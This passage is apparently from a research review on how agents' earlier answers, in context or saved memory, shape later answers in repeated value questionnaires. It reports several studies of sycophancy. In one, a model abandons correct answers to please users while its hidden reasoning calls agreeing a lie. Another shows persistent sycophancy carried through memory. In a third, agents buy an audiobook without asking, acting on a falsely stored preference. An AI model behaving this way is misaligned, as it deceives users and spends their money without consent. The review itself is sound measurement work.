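An agent that saves its reasoning along with its answers may be harder to talk out of both correct and wrong answers. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with a full, correct derivation, pressure added only 4 to 6 points to its reversals, compared with 17 to 32 when it saw just the result. A derivation with a planted error also protected the wrong answer, by 29 to 41 points compared with showing the wrong result alone. The protection from correct derivations was unclear on a new set of programs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

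### Moral questions compared with factual ones

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tried to make the same separation for moral questions. They told nine mostly older models that experts or a majority favoured one of two answers, without giving reasons. On factual questions, helpful hints moved the models from a wrong answer to the right one in 40.2% of cases, and misleading hints moved them from right to wrong in 31.8%. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good pressure from bad on moral questions.

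A simpler explanation is that the models' answers were unrelated to the benchmark's moral labels. Before any hint, they matched the labels 50.3% of the time, which is chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, hints toward the "right" and "wrong" options should change its answers equally often. GPT-4o scored 48.6% on items that the benchmark treats as having a normative answer, which may mean that something in the two-option format went wrong. The result is weak evidence about moral judgement.

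Studies disagree on whether models reverse moral answers more often than factual ones. Misleading hints moved moral answers more than factual ones in seven of Kim and Flanigan's nine models. Among answers that the models gave with over 90% confidence, the rates were 41.2% for moral answers and 19.3% for factual ones. Models also gave way most on moral disputes in Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, however, every commercial model resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Huang and Zhang found both patterns. On questions where GPT-5 mini's own answers were divided, the opposite opinion moved it 61 points more on moral stories than on arithmetic. Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points on the moral stories overall and by about 70 on arithmetic.

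Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes because developers penalise them during training for endorsing stereotypes. If so, an agent should reverse its answers less readily on values that its developer emphasised in training than on other values. Keeping minor promises is probably not one of the emphasised values, so the agent should reverse its answers about them more readily.

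Across the moral stories, the best predictor of reversal was how divided the model already was. Huang and Zhang had collected 21 fresh answers per story. The opposite opinion added about 40 points more reversals on stories where at least four of those answers went against the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most divided stories and 17.5 on the unanimous ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When experimenters altered the description of a conflict, verdicts that spread the blame flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one party. Some recent models hardly shift. Claude Opus 5 did not shift even on divided stories, and GPT-6 Astra reversed its first answer twice in 24,000 replays.

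An agent may also reverse an earlier answer because that answer was unusual for it. Huang and Zhang sometimes replayed an answer that the model had given in only a minority of its fresh tries. Under pressure, nine of ten models went back to their usual answer 32 to 77 percentage points more often than without it, and almost any line from the user was enough. So if the office assistant usually says 3 and its 2 in January was a fluke, a mild challenge in June could bring back the 3. A researcher would record a reversal under pressure, although the agent had returned to its ordinary view.

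### When a repeated question sounds like doubt

When a teacher repeats a question, it usually means that the answer was wrong, and a model trained on human conversation could draw the same inference when it is asked something twice. An agent without memory can't, because it doesn't know that the question was asked before. An agent whose notes include "Asked about promises" can recognize the repetition, and it may look for a better answer even though nothing about promises has changed.

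No study has tested this directly with questions about values asked months apart. The nearest evidence is a control in which Huang and Zhang asked the model for a final verdict "to settle it one way or the other" without challenging its earlier answer. On stories where the replayed answer was one the model rarely gave, a fresh answer would have differed from it 79% of the time, but the model changed the answer only about 33% of the time when it could see it. Neutrally repeating a question within one conversation seems to work more as a request for confirmation than as a challenge.

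Small changes of wording can remove that neutrality. The evidence above suggests that mentioning a different answer is the worst choice, as in "You said 2 last time. Wouldn't 4 be more accurate?" Saying that the earlier answer seems wrong is also risky, though its effect varies more with the exact words. In Huang and Zhang's tests on Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of "I don't think your answer is right" differed by 20 points from that of an earlier wording of the same objection. "Are you sure?" is fairly safe with most current models, but it serves no purpose in a questionnaire.

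The format of the prompts also affects how often a model reverses its answer. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to answer with only a letter from the user's challenge to the original question. On the same 36 questions, one small model then gave up its answer 19 percentage points more often, and another did so 8 points less often. Huang and Zhang asked every model both whether an act was wrong and whether it was acceptable. Under pressure, the replies often shifted towards "no" in a way that the model's verdict on the act did not explain. If a yes-or-no value questionnaire words all its items in one direction, that shift would look like a change of values.

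A sensible precaution is to use identical wording in every wave, leave out words such as "again" and "still", and explain that the questionnaire goes out on a fixed schedule whatever the answers were. This may help by giving the agent a reason for the repeat other than doubt about its earlier answers, but that is a guess. The explanation also tells the agent that it is being tested, which may affect its answers in other ways.

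### Asking the model why it changed

An agent's explanation of why it reversed an answer may be unreliable, because a model's account of its own firmness seems to come from general knowledge of AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve model configurations how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback in various exam subjects. The models almost always denied that they would, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.03 with their actual rates. The correlation rose to 0.37 when the models saw the exact questions, but it was 0.43 when they were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general". The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's rates best, with a correlation of 0.67.

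Explanations given alongside a particular answer are not much better. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might know, with instructions that favoured either the document or their own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model reached opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784 on a scale where 1 means identical) as in pairs with matching answers (0.817). In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described Tsutomu Seki both times as a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and played the guitar, but it accepted the document's claim that he was a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other.

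That measure reflects shared subject matter more than logic, so a single "not" that reverses an argument would barely change it. GPT-4o's reasoning did change reliably with its answer. On obscure facts, the models' stated confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the answer, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

Hidden reasoning may be more informative than the reply. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models when they abandoned a correct answer, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases. In a conversation about whether traffic lights weigh cars, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues infer that the model chooses to please the user. Their evidence shows that the model had not lost the fact, but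 it is harder to tell from the reasoning why the model conceded.

### A rule for predicting the outcome

Four factors give a rough prediction of whether a model will hold or reverse an earlier answer. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Factor | Favours holding | Favours reversing | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Fresh answers nearly all agree | Fresh answers are divided | Facts and moral stories, in many models |
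| Visibility | The model can see its earlier answer | It cannot | Facts, in four models; moral stories only by comparison with fresh answers |
| Whose answer it is | The text presents it as the model's own | The text credits another model | Latitude questions, in one small model |
| Source of the pressure | Nobody disagrees | Someone asserts the opposite, especially over many turns | Facts and moral stories, but models differ widely |

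The rule depends first on whether anyone disagrees with the model's answer. If nobody does, a model that sees its own earlier answer will usually keep it, even when its confidence is low. If somebody does, confidence matters most, but at any given confidence the model is more likely to keep its answer if it can see it. An answer credited to another model should be treated as if no answer were visible. Kumaran and colleagues tested part of this rule. They fitted a regression to general-knowledge questions using the model's initial confidence, whether its first answer was visible, and the advice it received. The same regression also predicted when Gemma 3 12B changed its mind on mathematics problems. It did not include whether the answer was credited to the model itself or to another model.

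It is least clear how the source of the pressure affects a model's answers. Kim and Flanigan found that appeals to experts moved models more than appeals to a majority did. But in Huang and Zhang's test, the models that yielded most to a stated opinion were not the ones that yielded most to a plain objection. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points for the opinion and 5 for the objection, while Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22, so a researcher would have to measure each agent separately. Memory adds another source of pressure, because an agent's notes can contain arguments against its current answer. In an experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models gave way more when an opposing argument carried their own name.

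Nobody has varied all four factors together, or tested the rule on value questions when the agent reads its earlier answers in saved notes. The rule predicts that the office assistant, asked a neutral question in June with the January note in view, will answer 2 again. If a colleague has just told the assistant that keeping such promises is foolish, the prediction depends on how divided its answers are without the note, which the researcher can learn only by asking copies that have not seen it. If the assistant changes its answer and saves the new one, the colleague's remark may also affect the next wave.

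## How one answer shifts the answers to other questions

When a questionnaire asks different questions, the answer to one can change the answer to the next. Pollsters have seen this in people. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, compared with 57% when they had just answered the same question about Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% to 60% when he came after Clinton.

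In a language model, the corresponding effect is coupling, in which the model's answer to one question shifts its answer to a different one. Coupling doesn't require memory of an earlier wave, because when a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, each item can influence the items after it.

### Measuring the shift

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured coupling in 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with between half a billion and 73 billion parameters. He chose 120 entities (activities, foods, animals and social groups) and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each kind of entity. The questions about chess include whether it is a sport, an art form or mainly a hobby, and those about politicians include whether most are honest and whether most are overpaid. This gives 30 ordered pairs of questions per entity and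 3,600 in all.

For each pair of questions, Armstrong asked the model one question, filled in "Yes" or "No" as its answer, and then asked the other. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. The "Yes" and "No" versions of a conversation differ in only one token, so any difference in the later answer comes from it.

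He measured the later answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Coupling, written $\kappa$, is the difference in log-odds between the two versions:

$$\ell = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}, \qquad \kappa = \ell_{\text{after Yes}} - \ell_{\text{after No}}$$

Suppose a researcher asks the office assistant whether small promises are binding, and then whether it would inconvenience a colleague to keep one. If the probability of "Yes" to the second question is 0.80 after a "Yes" to the first and 0.60 after a "No", the log-odds are log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The coupling is the difference between them, 0.98. A positive coupling means that "Yes" to the second question is more likely after a "Yes" to the first than after a "No", and a negative coupling means that it is less likely.

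The same coupling can produce a large or small change in probability. A shift of 0.98 in log-odds moves a probability from 0.60 to 0.80, but it also moves one from 0.974 to 0.990, a change that a researcher who sampled a few answers would not notice. This affects Armstrong's results because, in about two-thirds of the test pairs, the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) gave one answer to the later question a probability of at least 99% when he asked that question alone. Even so, changing the earlier answer moved the probability of "Yes" by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the 22 models, and by 0.71 in the other, Qwen3-0.6B, where it always moved in the direction of the earlier answer.

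Coupling compares the effect of an earlier "Yes" with that of an earlier "No", so it doesn't measure the effect of being asked at all. Suppose the assistant would say "Yes" about the colleague 50% of the time with no earlier question. Then both 0.80 and 0.60 are too high, but the coupling is still 0.98. *Don't Ask* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It used statistical readings of models' internal activity to track the effect of asking for a numerical rating. The request moved the readings by about three standard deviations, on average in the same direction whether it concerned the user or the model's own feelings. The readings still depended partly on the earlier conversation.

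### The commitment direction

As a model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers updates the list. Armstrong recorded the list at the answer token after a "Yes" and after a "No" to the same question, and subtracted one from the other:

$$d_q = h(\text{Yes};\, q) - h(\text{No};\, q)$$

He calls the result the commitment direction of question $q$. He compared the directions of different questions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The more similar the directions of two questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?", the more positive the coupling between the questions tended to be. On entities he had held back from the analysis, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models and tended to be higher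 in larger models.

This prediction is impressive because each direction comes from a conversation that contains only one question. Part of the prediction's success comes from similar questions having similar directions. After Armstrong allowed for similarity in the wording and in the model's state before it answered, the correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.68. Models with random weights mostly showed almost no correlation.

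A correlation doesn't show that the direction causes the coupling, so Armstrong removed it. He averaged the directions of many questions into a single shared direction $g$ for each model, and then changed the model's internal numbers while it read:

$$h \leftarrow h - \big((h \cdot g) - m\big)\, g$$

Here $h \cdot g$ is how far the model's state lies along the shared direction, and $m$ is its average in ordinary text. The edit sets $h \cdot g$ to $m$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Making this edit at every token across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. The same edit along a random direction left between 75% and 106%.

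The trace that an earlier answer leaves in a model seems to have little to do with the question's subject. A direction averaged over foods, animals and activities carried nearly all of the effect on questions about politicians that a single edit could carry. Removing the direction also changed answers to questions that Armstrong asked on their own. Even with a refined edit that barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, Qwen3-4B kept its original answer to only 66% of single questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no.

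"Commitment" may be too strong a word, because Armstrong always put the forced answer in the model's own turn, never in another speaker's. His experiment therefore can't show whether the effect on other questions depends on the answer being attributed to the model, as the self-consistency effect on a repeated question does.

### When an answer pushes the next one the opposite way

In many models, an answer usually pushed later answers in the opposite direction, contrary to what one would expect. Only 16% of pairs had positive coupling in Qwen2.5-14B and 19% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 93% in the version of Mistral-7B without instruction tuning.

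Armstrong traced the difference to the later question. He added a step of fixed size along the shared direction and recorded how each question's answer changed. The change in the later question's answer predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models he tested this way, while the strength of the trace left by the earlier question did not. An earlier "Yes" leaves much the same trace in the model whatever the subject, and how the model processes the next question determines which way that trace shifts the answer.

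Instruction tuning changes that processing. In the original versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B, a step towards "Yes" did not, on average, move the answer to any question towards "No". After instruction tuning, it did so for 49% of questions in Mistral-7B and 14% in Qwen3-4B. The figure was 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same original model as Qwen3-4B.

These experiments show where the reversal occurs, but not why training produces it. Some reversals are reasonable, since a person who has just called a tomato a fruit has grounds for denying that it is a vegetable. But the three original models faced the same questions, and all had more positively coupled pairs than their instruction-tuned versions. One untested explanation is that a model trained only to continue text tends to continue a run of yeses, and later training teaches it to treat the next question as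 a request for something new.

Changing the system prompt can also reverse the sign of the coupling. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that mattered most for the coupling under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. In the five other models he tested with both prompts, the share of positive pairs changed by at most 17 percentage points.

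Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed mostly negative coupling as a survey respondent and mostly positive coupling as an assistant, so inference about the person it was playing can't be the main cause in that model. Such inference should make coupling more positive for the survey respondent than for the assistant. If a model is playing a random adult who has just called most politicians honest, that adult is more likely to call them trustworthy as well. An assistant answering for itself has less reason to learn about its own character from its last reply.

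Armstrong's results come from a narrow setting. He forced the model's earlier answers, including some it would hardly ever give, such as denying that chess is a game. Every answer was a single word, whereas many value probes use a scale of six or ten points. He switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, and the other families he tested are older models that don't reason at length before answering. He tested no closed frontier models because his method requires access to a model's internal numbers. A researcher could estimate coupling without that access, from repeated answers through an ordinary interface, but Armstrong did not do this.

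### A model's earlier response as plain text

Forcing a model to give a one-word answer is enough to shift its answers to other questions. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied the effect of whole sentences, including the model's own. Entrainment is a model's tendency to give a higher probability to text that already appears in its context. They tested 26 models on factual questions and on questions from the World Values Survey.

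For 135 survey items, Liu and Chu had GPT-5.4 write a statement supporting each position and another opposing it. They used five items to supply contexts and tested on the other 130. In one condition, the model saw a statement answering a different item before the test question, such as a sentence about preferring neighbours who share one's language and customs before "How important is family in your life?" In another condition, the model answered the test question without any context, then answered it again with its first response as context.

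They recorded how often the new response took the same side as the response without context. These are the average percentages over six models, three of them instruction-tuned:

| Text placed before the question | Model had supported the position | Model had opposed the position |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own response | 94.4 | 79.1 |
| A supporting statement on another item | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| An opposing statement on another item | 73.4 | 63.6 |

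Models kept their position more often after seeing their own response than after seeing a statement about something else, but they didn't always give the same answer. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B kept an opposing position only 52.8% of the time after seeing its own opposing response, so the average partly reflects one unusual model. Its accuracy on factual questions also fell from 80.8% to 53.2% when its own answer preceded the question, while the accuracy of the other five models changed by at most four points.

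Liu and Chu put the response before the question without a label, so the model wasn't told that it had written it. Kumaran and colleagues told their models which answer was their own, and this difference may explain why the effect was weaker in Liu and Chu's study. An agent that finds an unattributed sentence in a file is closer to the situation of Liu and Chu's models.

The percentages also combine influence with noise. The comparison doesn't include how often two responses without any context would agree, and responses were classified as supporting or opposing by text similarity, which can fail to distinguish a statement from its denial. The difference between the last two rows is more reliable, because the same noise should affect both. Replacing an opposing statement on another item with a supporting one raised the share of supporting answers that survived by 8.7 points and lowered the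 share for opposing answers by the same amount, even though the other item could be unrelated to the question.

Larger models copy earlier statements less, but those statements may influence their answers to other questions more. Within the Qwen3 family, seeing a statement multiplied the probability of repeating it by about 50 per token in the smallest model and by about 28 in the largest. But seeing a supporting statement raised the probability of a supporting answer to another item by about 6% per token in the smallest model and about 31% in the largest. Statements on the opposite side from the context also became more probable, so much of this growth probably reflects shared topic and style rather than opinion.

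### Habits that last through a conversation

Behaviour can carry over between answers, as opinions can. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request, flatters a user or invents a fact is more likely to do the same in its next reply. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and dataset, and marked whether each reply showed the behaviour. They then added the probability that the behaviour recurs after a reply that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't.

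If the previous reply makes no difference, this sum is exactly 1. For example, a model that refuses 30% of the time regardless of history scores 0.3 + 0.7. The sum averaged 1.31 across six datasets and three open models. It was 1.57 and 1.59 on the two refusal datasets, and 1.12 and 1.13 on the two that tested for invented facts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40, with refusals left out because the companies' filters would have interfered. The sum was higher where the model's internal states with and without the behaviour were further apart (rank correlation 0.78).

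The refusal figures probably overstate the influence of conversation history. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so a harmful request usually followed another harmful request. Even a model with no memory of its previous reply would then often refuse twice in a row. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence in refusals disappeared. They attribute this to history having less influence in a conversation without a coherent topic, but the same drop would occur if the persistence had come from the similarity of neighbouring questions.

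They ran a better test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which they held the question fixed and compared replies to it after different histories. The sums were between 1.03 and 1.20 across the six datasets, with 1.05 and 1.17 for refusal. The effect remained but was much smaller, though the comparison is rough because the earlier averages cover three models. Some value probes are tasks instead of questions, such as a request the agent ought to decline, and this bias could carry over from one task to the next when a conversation contains a series of them.

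### Deleting the model's past responses

The simplest remedy is to remove the model's earlier answers from the context before asking again. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this with four models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, on 350 real conversations. They compared the full history with several shorter versions. One kept the user's messages but replaced each past response with a placeholder, and in another the model summarised each response in a sentence. GPT-5 judged which history led to the better reply.

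In three of the four models, one-sentence summaries did about as well as the full history on quality, or better. The placeholder lowered quality somewhat. These main tests used responses from the original logs, mostly written by other models. In a separate test with each model's own responses, the placeholder did better than the full history for two models and worse on quality for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. The evidence that models do well without their own earlier words is therefore mixed, at least in ordinary conversation, where users often refer back to something the model wrote.

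Past responses also caused errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) as wrongly carrying something over from an earlier response. In a typical case, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method, and the model kept a setting that suited only the first. When experimenters revealed school mathematics problems a piece at a time, models also solved some of them better without their earlier attempts. An invented detail in an early reply could otherwise make the final answer wrong.

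To check that the responses themselves caused the flags, and not just the length of the history, Huang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated text of equal length for the 96 replies in the three most common categories. The judge flagged none of the new replies. This evidence is limited because the substitutes were random Wikipedia passages or code snippets, and a reply can hardly carry over a particular setting or false fact from a response that no longer contains it. They also did not report regenerating the same replies with the original history, which would show how many flags came from chance. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised that something had gone wrong "in my earlier replies", although the experimenters had put the irrelevant text there.

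Deleting earlier answers should do much less harm in a questionnaire than in a conversation. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of later user messages as requests that a model could answer without any history, and nearly every questionnaire item can be answered that way. Summarizing the earlier answers would not help, because the summary still contains them, and a single word was enough to shift the next answer in Armstrong's tests. Replacing each answer with a placeholder removes it but leaves the earlier questions in view, and those questions may have effects of their own.

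### Items in one conversation are not independent

Researchers usually average several items to reduce noise, and the calculation assumes that each answer is a separate observation. Take the two questions about promises again, and suppose the assistant says "Yes" to the one about binding promises 75% of the time. With the probabilities above, it also says "Yes" about the colleague 75% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60), so neither average looks odd. But the two answers now have a correlation of 0.2. The number of independent answers that $n$ items with an average correlation $r$ are worth is

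$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Two such items give only as much information as 1.67 independent answers, and ten give only as much as 3.6. A random "No" early in the questionnaire can make later "No" answers more likely, which is one way testing can produce apparent drift. Negative coupling makes the average vary less than it would with independent answers, because the later answer tends to cancel the earlier one. If "Yes" about the colleague had a probability of 0.70 after a "Yes" and 0.90 after a "No", the correlation would be −0.2 and the two items would give as much information as 2.5 independent answers.

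Survey researchers test pairs of questions for order effects with the QQ equality, which requires the chance that someone gives the same answer to both questions to be equal in either order. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) notes that a model that always repeats its previous answer passes this test, because its two answers match every time in both orders. Kang also found that changing which label stood for which answer changed several of the test results. Kang recommends swapping the labels and screening out items to which a model nearly always gives the same answer before drawing conclusions about how it arrived at its answers.

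A researcher who worries that an agent will recall its January answer might write a new question on the same subject for June. This stops the agent from copying the old answer but doesn't remove its influence. Armstrong's pairs were different questions about the same thing, and all of his models showed coupling. The January answer might pull the new one towards it or push it away, so the researcher would have to measure the effect in that agent, under that system prompt, to correct for it.

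Changing the subject between questions may weaken the influence of earlier answers, but Liu and Chu found that contexts drawn from other survey items still shifted answers. Asking every item in a fresh conversation, as Kovač and colleagues did with their 40 portraits, is the reliable way to keep answers from influencing each other within a wave, as long as the agent does not save its answers and read them back between items.

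## Earlier answers recalled from saved memory

The office assistant's January answer about promises can reach the June test through saved memory only if the agent saves it, later rewriting doesn't remove it, and the software retrieves it when the researcher asks again. Its wording and the name attached to it can change in the process.

### Whether the agent saves the answer

Agents differ in what they save. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audits the memories of two personal agents, OpenJarvis and Hermes. When its memory service is on, OpenJarvis extracts facts about the user after every turn and stores them in a file. Hermes updates a profile of the user, a general memory file and a set of skills, which are reusable instructions for tasks. It can also search a database of old conversations. An agent's own opinion about promises would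 fit in Hermes's general memory. OpenJarvis collects only facts about the user, so it may not save the opinion at all, or may save it as the user's.

The wording of a statement also affects whether an agent keeps it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models in Hermes and OpenClaw, another personal agent. In each task, a simulated user made a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The experimenters then wiped the conversation and asked three questions in a new session, so the claim could carry over only through what the agent had saved. They presented each claim in several ways. Under Hermes, agents saved the claim in 23% of runs when the user presented it as a personal opinion, 57% when the user presented it as a method for future tasks, and 74% when the user presented it as a note they had written. OpenClaw agents saved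 7% of the opinions and 77% of the methods.

Those were users' claims, and agents may treat their own statements differently. If the pattern holds, though, the form of a value probe affects how long the agent's answer stays in memory. A "2" on a six-point scale resembles a passing opinion, while a question about how the agent would handle promises in future invites a rule, which agents save much more readily. Newer models save less. Under Hermes, GPT-5.5 saved the claim in 58.9% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 20.0%. Under OpenClaw, the rates were 18.4% and 10.1%.

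### What rewriting does to it

Later sessions can change what the agent has saved. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes memory management as a choice among adding, updating, deleting and retrieving entries. Mem0, a widely used memory system, compares each new fact with similar entries before it adds, updates or deletes anything. A-Mem keeps linked notes and revises related ones when a new note arrives. So if the assistant answers the promise question again in April, the new answer may replace the January one, be stored beside it or change its wording.

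Agents often keep an outdated entry in memory after it has been replaced. Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. They placed these in simulated histories of 18 sessions over two to five months and varied the user's response. In one version, the user accepts the arrangement and later replaces it. The agent Hermes still held the outdated arrangement in 27% of these cases with a Qwen model and 47% with a DeepSeek model. Another agent, OpenJarvis, held it in at most 1%. An agent that has changed its mind may therefore keep reading its old view, and how often this happens depends as much on the memory software as on the model.

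The audit also found that the saved text did not reliably record who had agreed to what. In another version, the user ignores the proposal and asks about something else, such as how to get grass stains out of jeans. Hermes and OpenJarvis saved 22% to 65% of these proposals, depending on the model, and recorded 86% to 100% of the saved ones as confirmed information or facts about the user. Multiplying the two rates for each agent and model shows that 19% to 63% of all ignored proposals were recorded as if the user had settled them.

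In a separate test, a user ignored a suggestion to buy audiobooks narrated by their authors, but LangMem, another memory system, stored a preference for them and cited a purchase as evidence. The user had expressed no such preference. All four models that later read the entry bought another audiobook on that basis without asking the user.

Some systems make this mistake far less often. In a smaller test with 40 scenarios, 77% of LangMem's memories of ignored proposals presented them as general preferences, compared with 10% for Mem0 and 2% for MemOS. The 86% to 100% range also depends on classifications by a language model, DeepSeek-Flash, and the human check covered a different judge's classifications.

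The finding is relevant to value probes because these proposals were the assistant's own words. If an agent tells a researcher in January that it would keep a promise, it could read in its saved memory in June that its user believes promises should be kept. Memory can also drop conditions. OpenJarvis preserved the limits that users had put on an arrangement in only 4% to 11% of the cases it stored, so a saved version of the agent's answer might omit a condition such as "unless someone stood to be badly hurt".

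Some agents rewrite their whole memory at every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, express the update as

$$p_t = f_\theta(g,\ p_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the new summary, $g$ the current task, $p_{t-1}$ the previous summary, $a_{t-1}$ the agent's last action and $o_t$ what it now observes. Because the old summary is an input, a false sentence can pass from one version to the next without the agent ever inferring it again. Choi and colleagues call this persistence of errors self-consistency bias. Despite the similar name, it differs from the self-consistency effect, because it covers any false claim that survives rewriting, whether or not the model treats the text as its own.

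The evidence is one episode in a simulated environment, which the researchers selected after the fact. The agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as holding an unknown substance, but the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. One update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, although the same observation contradicted both. The claim about the pot lasted through further updates, became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. The location later became wrong again. A single episode can't show how common such errors are, and the study used small models of two to three billion parameters.

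An agent would probably be even less likely to reject a saved sentence about its values. An empty pot plainly contradicts a description of a full one, but no single observation contradicts "I keep my promises" so directly. Only the agent's own record of its conduct could contradict it.

Choi and colleagues also trained agents with four extra objectives meant to improve their summaries. The best objective raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks in one benchmark from 45.2 to 49.0. They did not measure whether the summaries contained fewer false claims, and they point out that a summary can lose errors simply by leaving out history, which also removes true facts.

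Rewriting can also remove the January answer. If each update independently has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that it remains after 100 updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each update has a 95% chance of keeping it, that falls below 1%.

### Why a repeated question finds its old answer

Many memory systems retrieve entries by similarity. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a message arrives, the system compares its vector $u$ with the vector $v$ of each stored entry,

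$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

and adds the closest entries to the context. Chen and colleagues set the number of entries at five.

When a researcher repeats a question word for word, the search query nearly matches part of the saved entry. As a simplification, suppose the vector of a saved question and answer is three parts question and one part answer, with the two parts at right angles. Its similarity to the bare question is then 3/√(3² + 1²) = 0.95, whether the answer was 2 or 5. A March note might describe a colleague who lost a morning because the assistant had kept quiet. That note concerns the same subject in different words, so it will usually score lower, although such an experience might have changed the assistant's view. Rewording the June question helps only a little, because the vectors reflect meaning more than exact words.

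Repeated waves could make this worse. If the system stores each wave's answer as a separate entry, the agent's earlier answers to one question could fill all five places after five waves, leaving no room for anything it has experienced since.

An answer stored without its question is much harder to find. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge whether the text in each memory system showed if the user had accepted a proposal, first from everything in the store and then from what the system retrieved for the later request. These are the percentages of cases in which it did:

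| Memory system | Everything stored | Text retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 94 | 0 |
| MemOS | 63 | 56 |
| Mem0 | 24 | 14 |
| LangMem | 14 | 14 |

A-Mem stored the information almost every time but never retrieved it. Chen and colleagues explain that a short reply of agreement contains few words about the subject, so a search on the subject misses it. An entry containing only "2" would be just as hard to find. Mem0 and LangMem lost most of the information when they wrote the entry, so better retrieval could not have recovered it.

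Some systems also take age into account. Lam and colleagues include in their conceptual design a rule that lowers an entry's weight the longer it goes unused:

$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the system last retrieved the entry, $\eta$ sets how fast the weight falls, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. With $\eta$ at 60 days and $\kappa$ at 1, an answer last retrieved 150 days ago has a weight of 0.08. If the researcher asks every 30 days, the system retrieves the answer in each wave and $\Delta\tau$ resets to zero, so the weight never falls below 0.61. Under such a rule, frequent testing keeps the old answer easy to recall.

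Other agents can recall some things without a search. OpenJarvis puts its stored facts straight into the context, up to a limit of 2,048 tokens. Hermes has to decide to search its old conversations, and it did so in 20% of tests with the Qwen model and 6% with the DeepSeek model. Hermes could therefore have the full record of the January conversation in its database and never read it in any wave.

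### What saved text does to later answers

Saved text can affect an agent's answers in a new session even when the user doesn't mention it. In one of Mao and colleagues' tasks, a user insisted that discarding belongings is never right and recommended a method of cataloguing and keeping everything. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent advised the client to catalogue every item. Mao and colleagues call this persistent sycophancy because the agent's agreement outlasts the original conversation.

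Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Each figure is the average of four measures scored by a language model. The 35.6% rate is high because a model may side with such a claim even with no memory of it. When the later questions were in a different domain from the claim, the rates were 43.4% and 17.8%.

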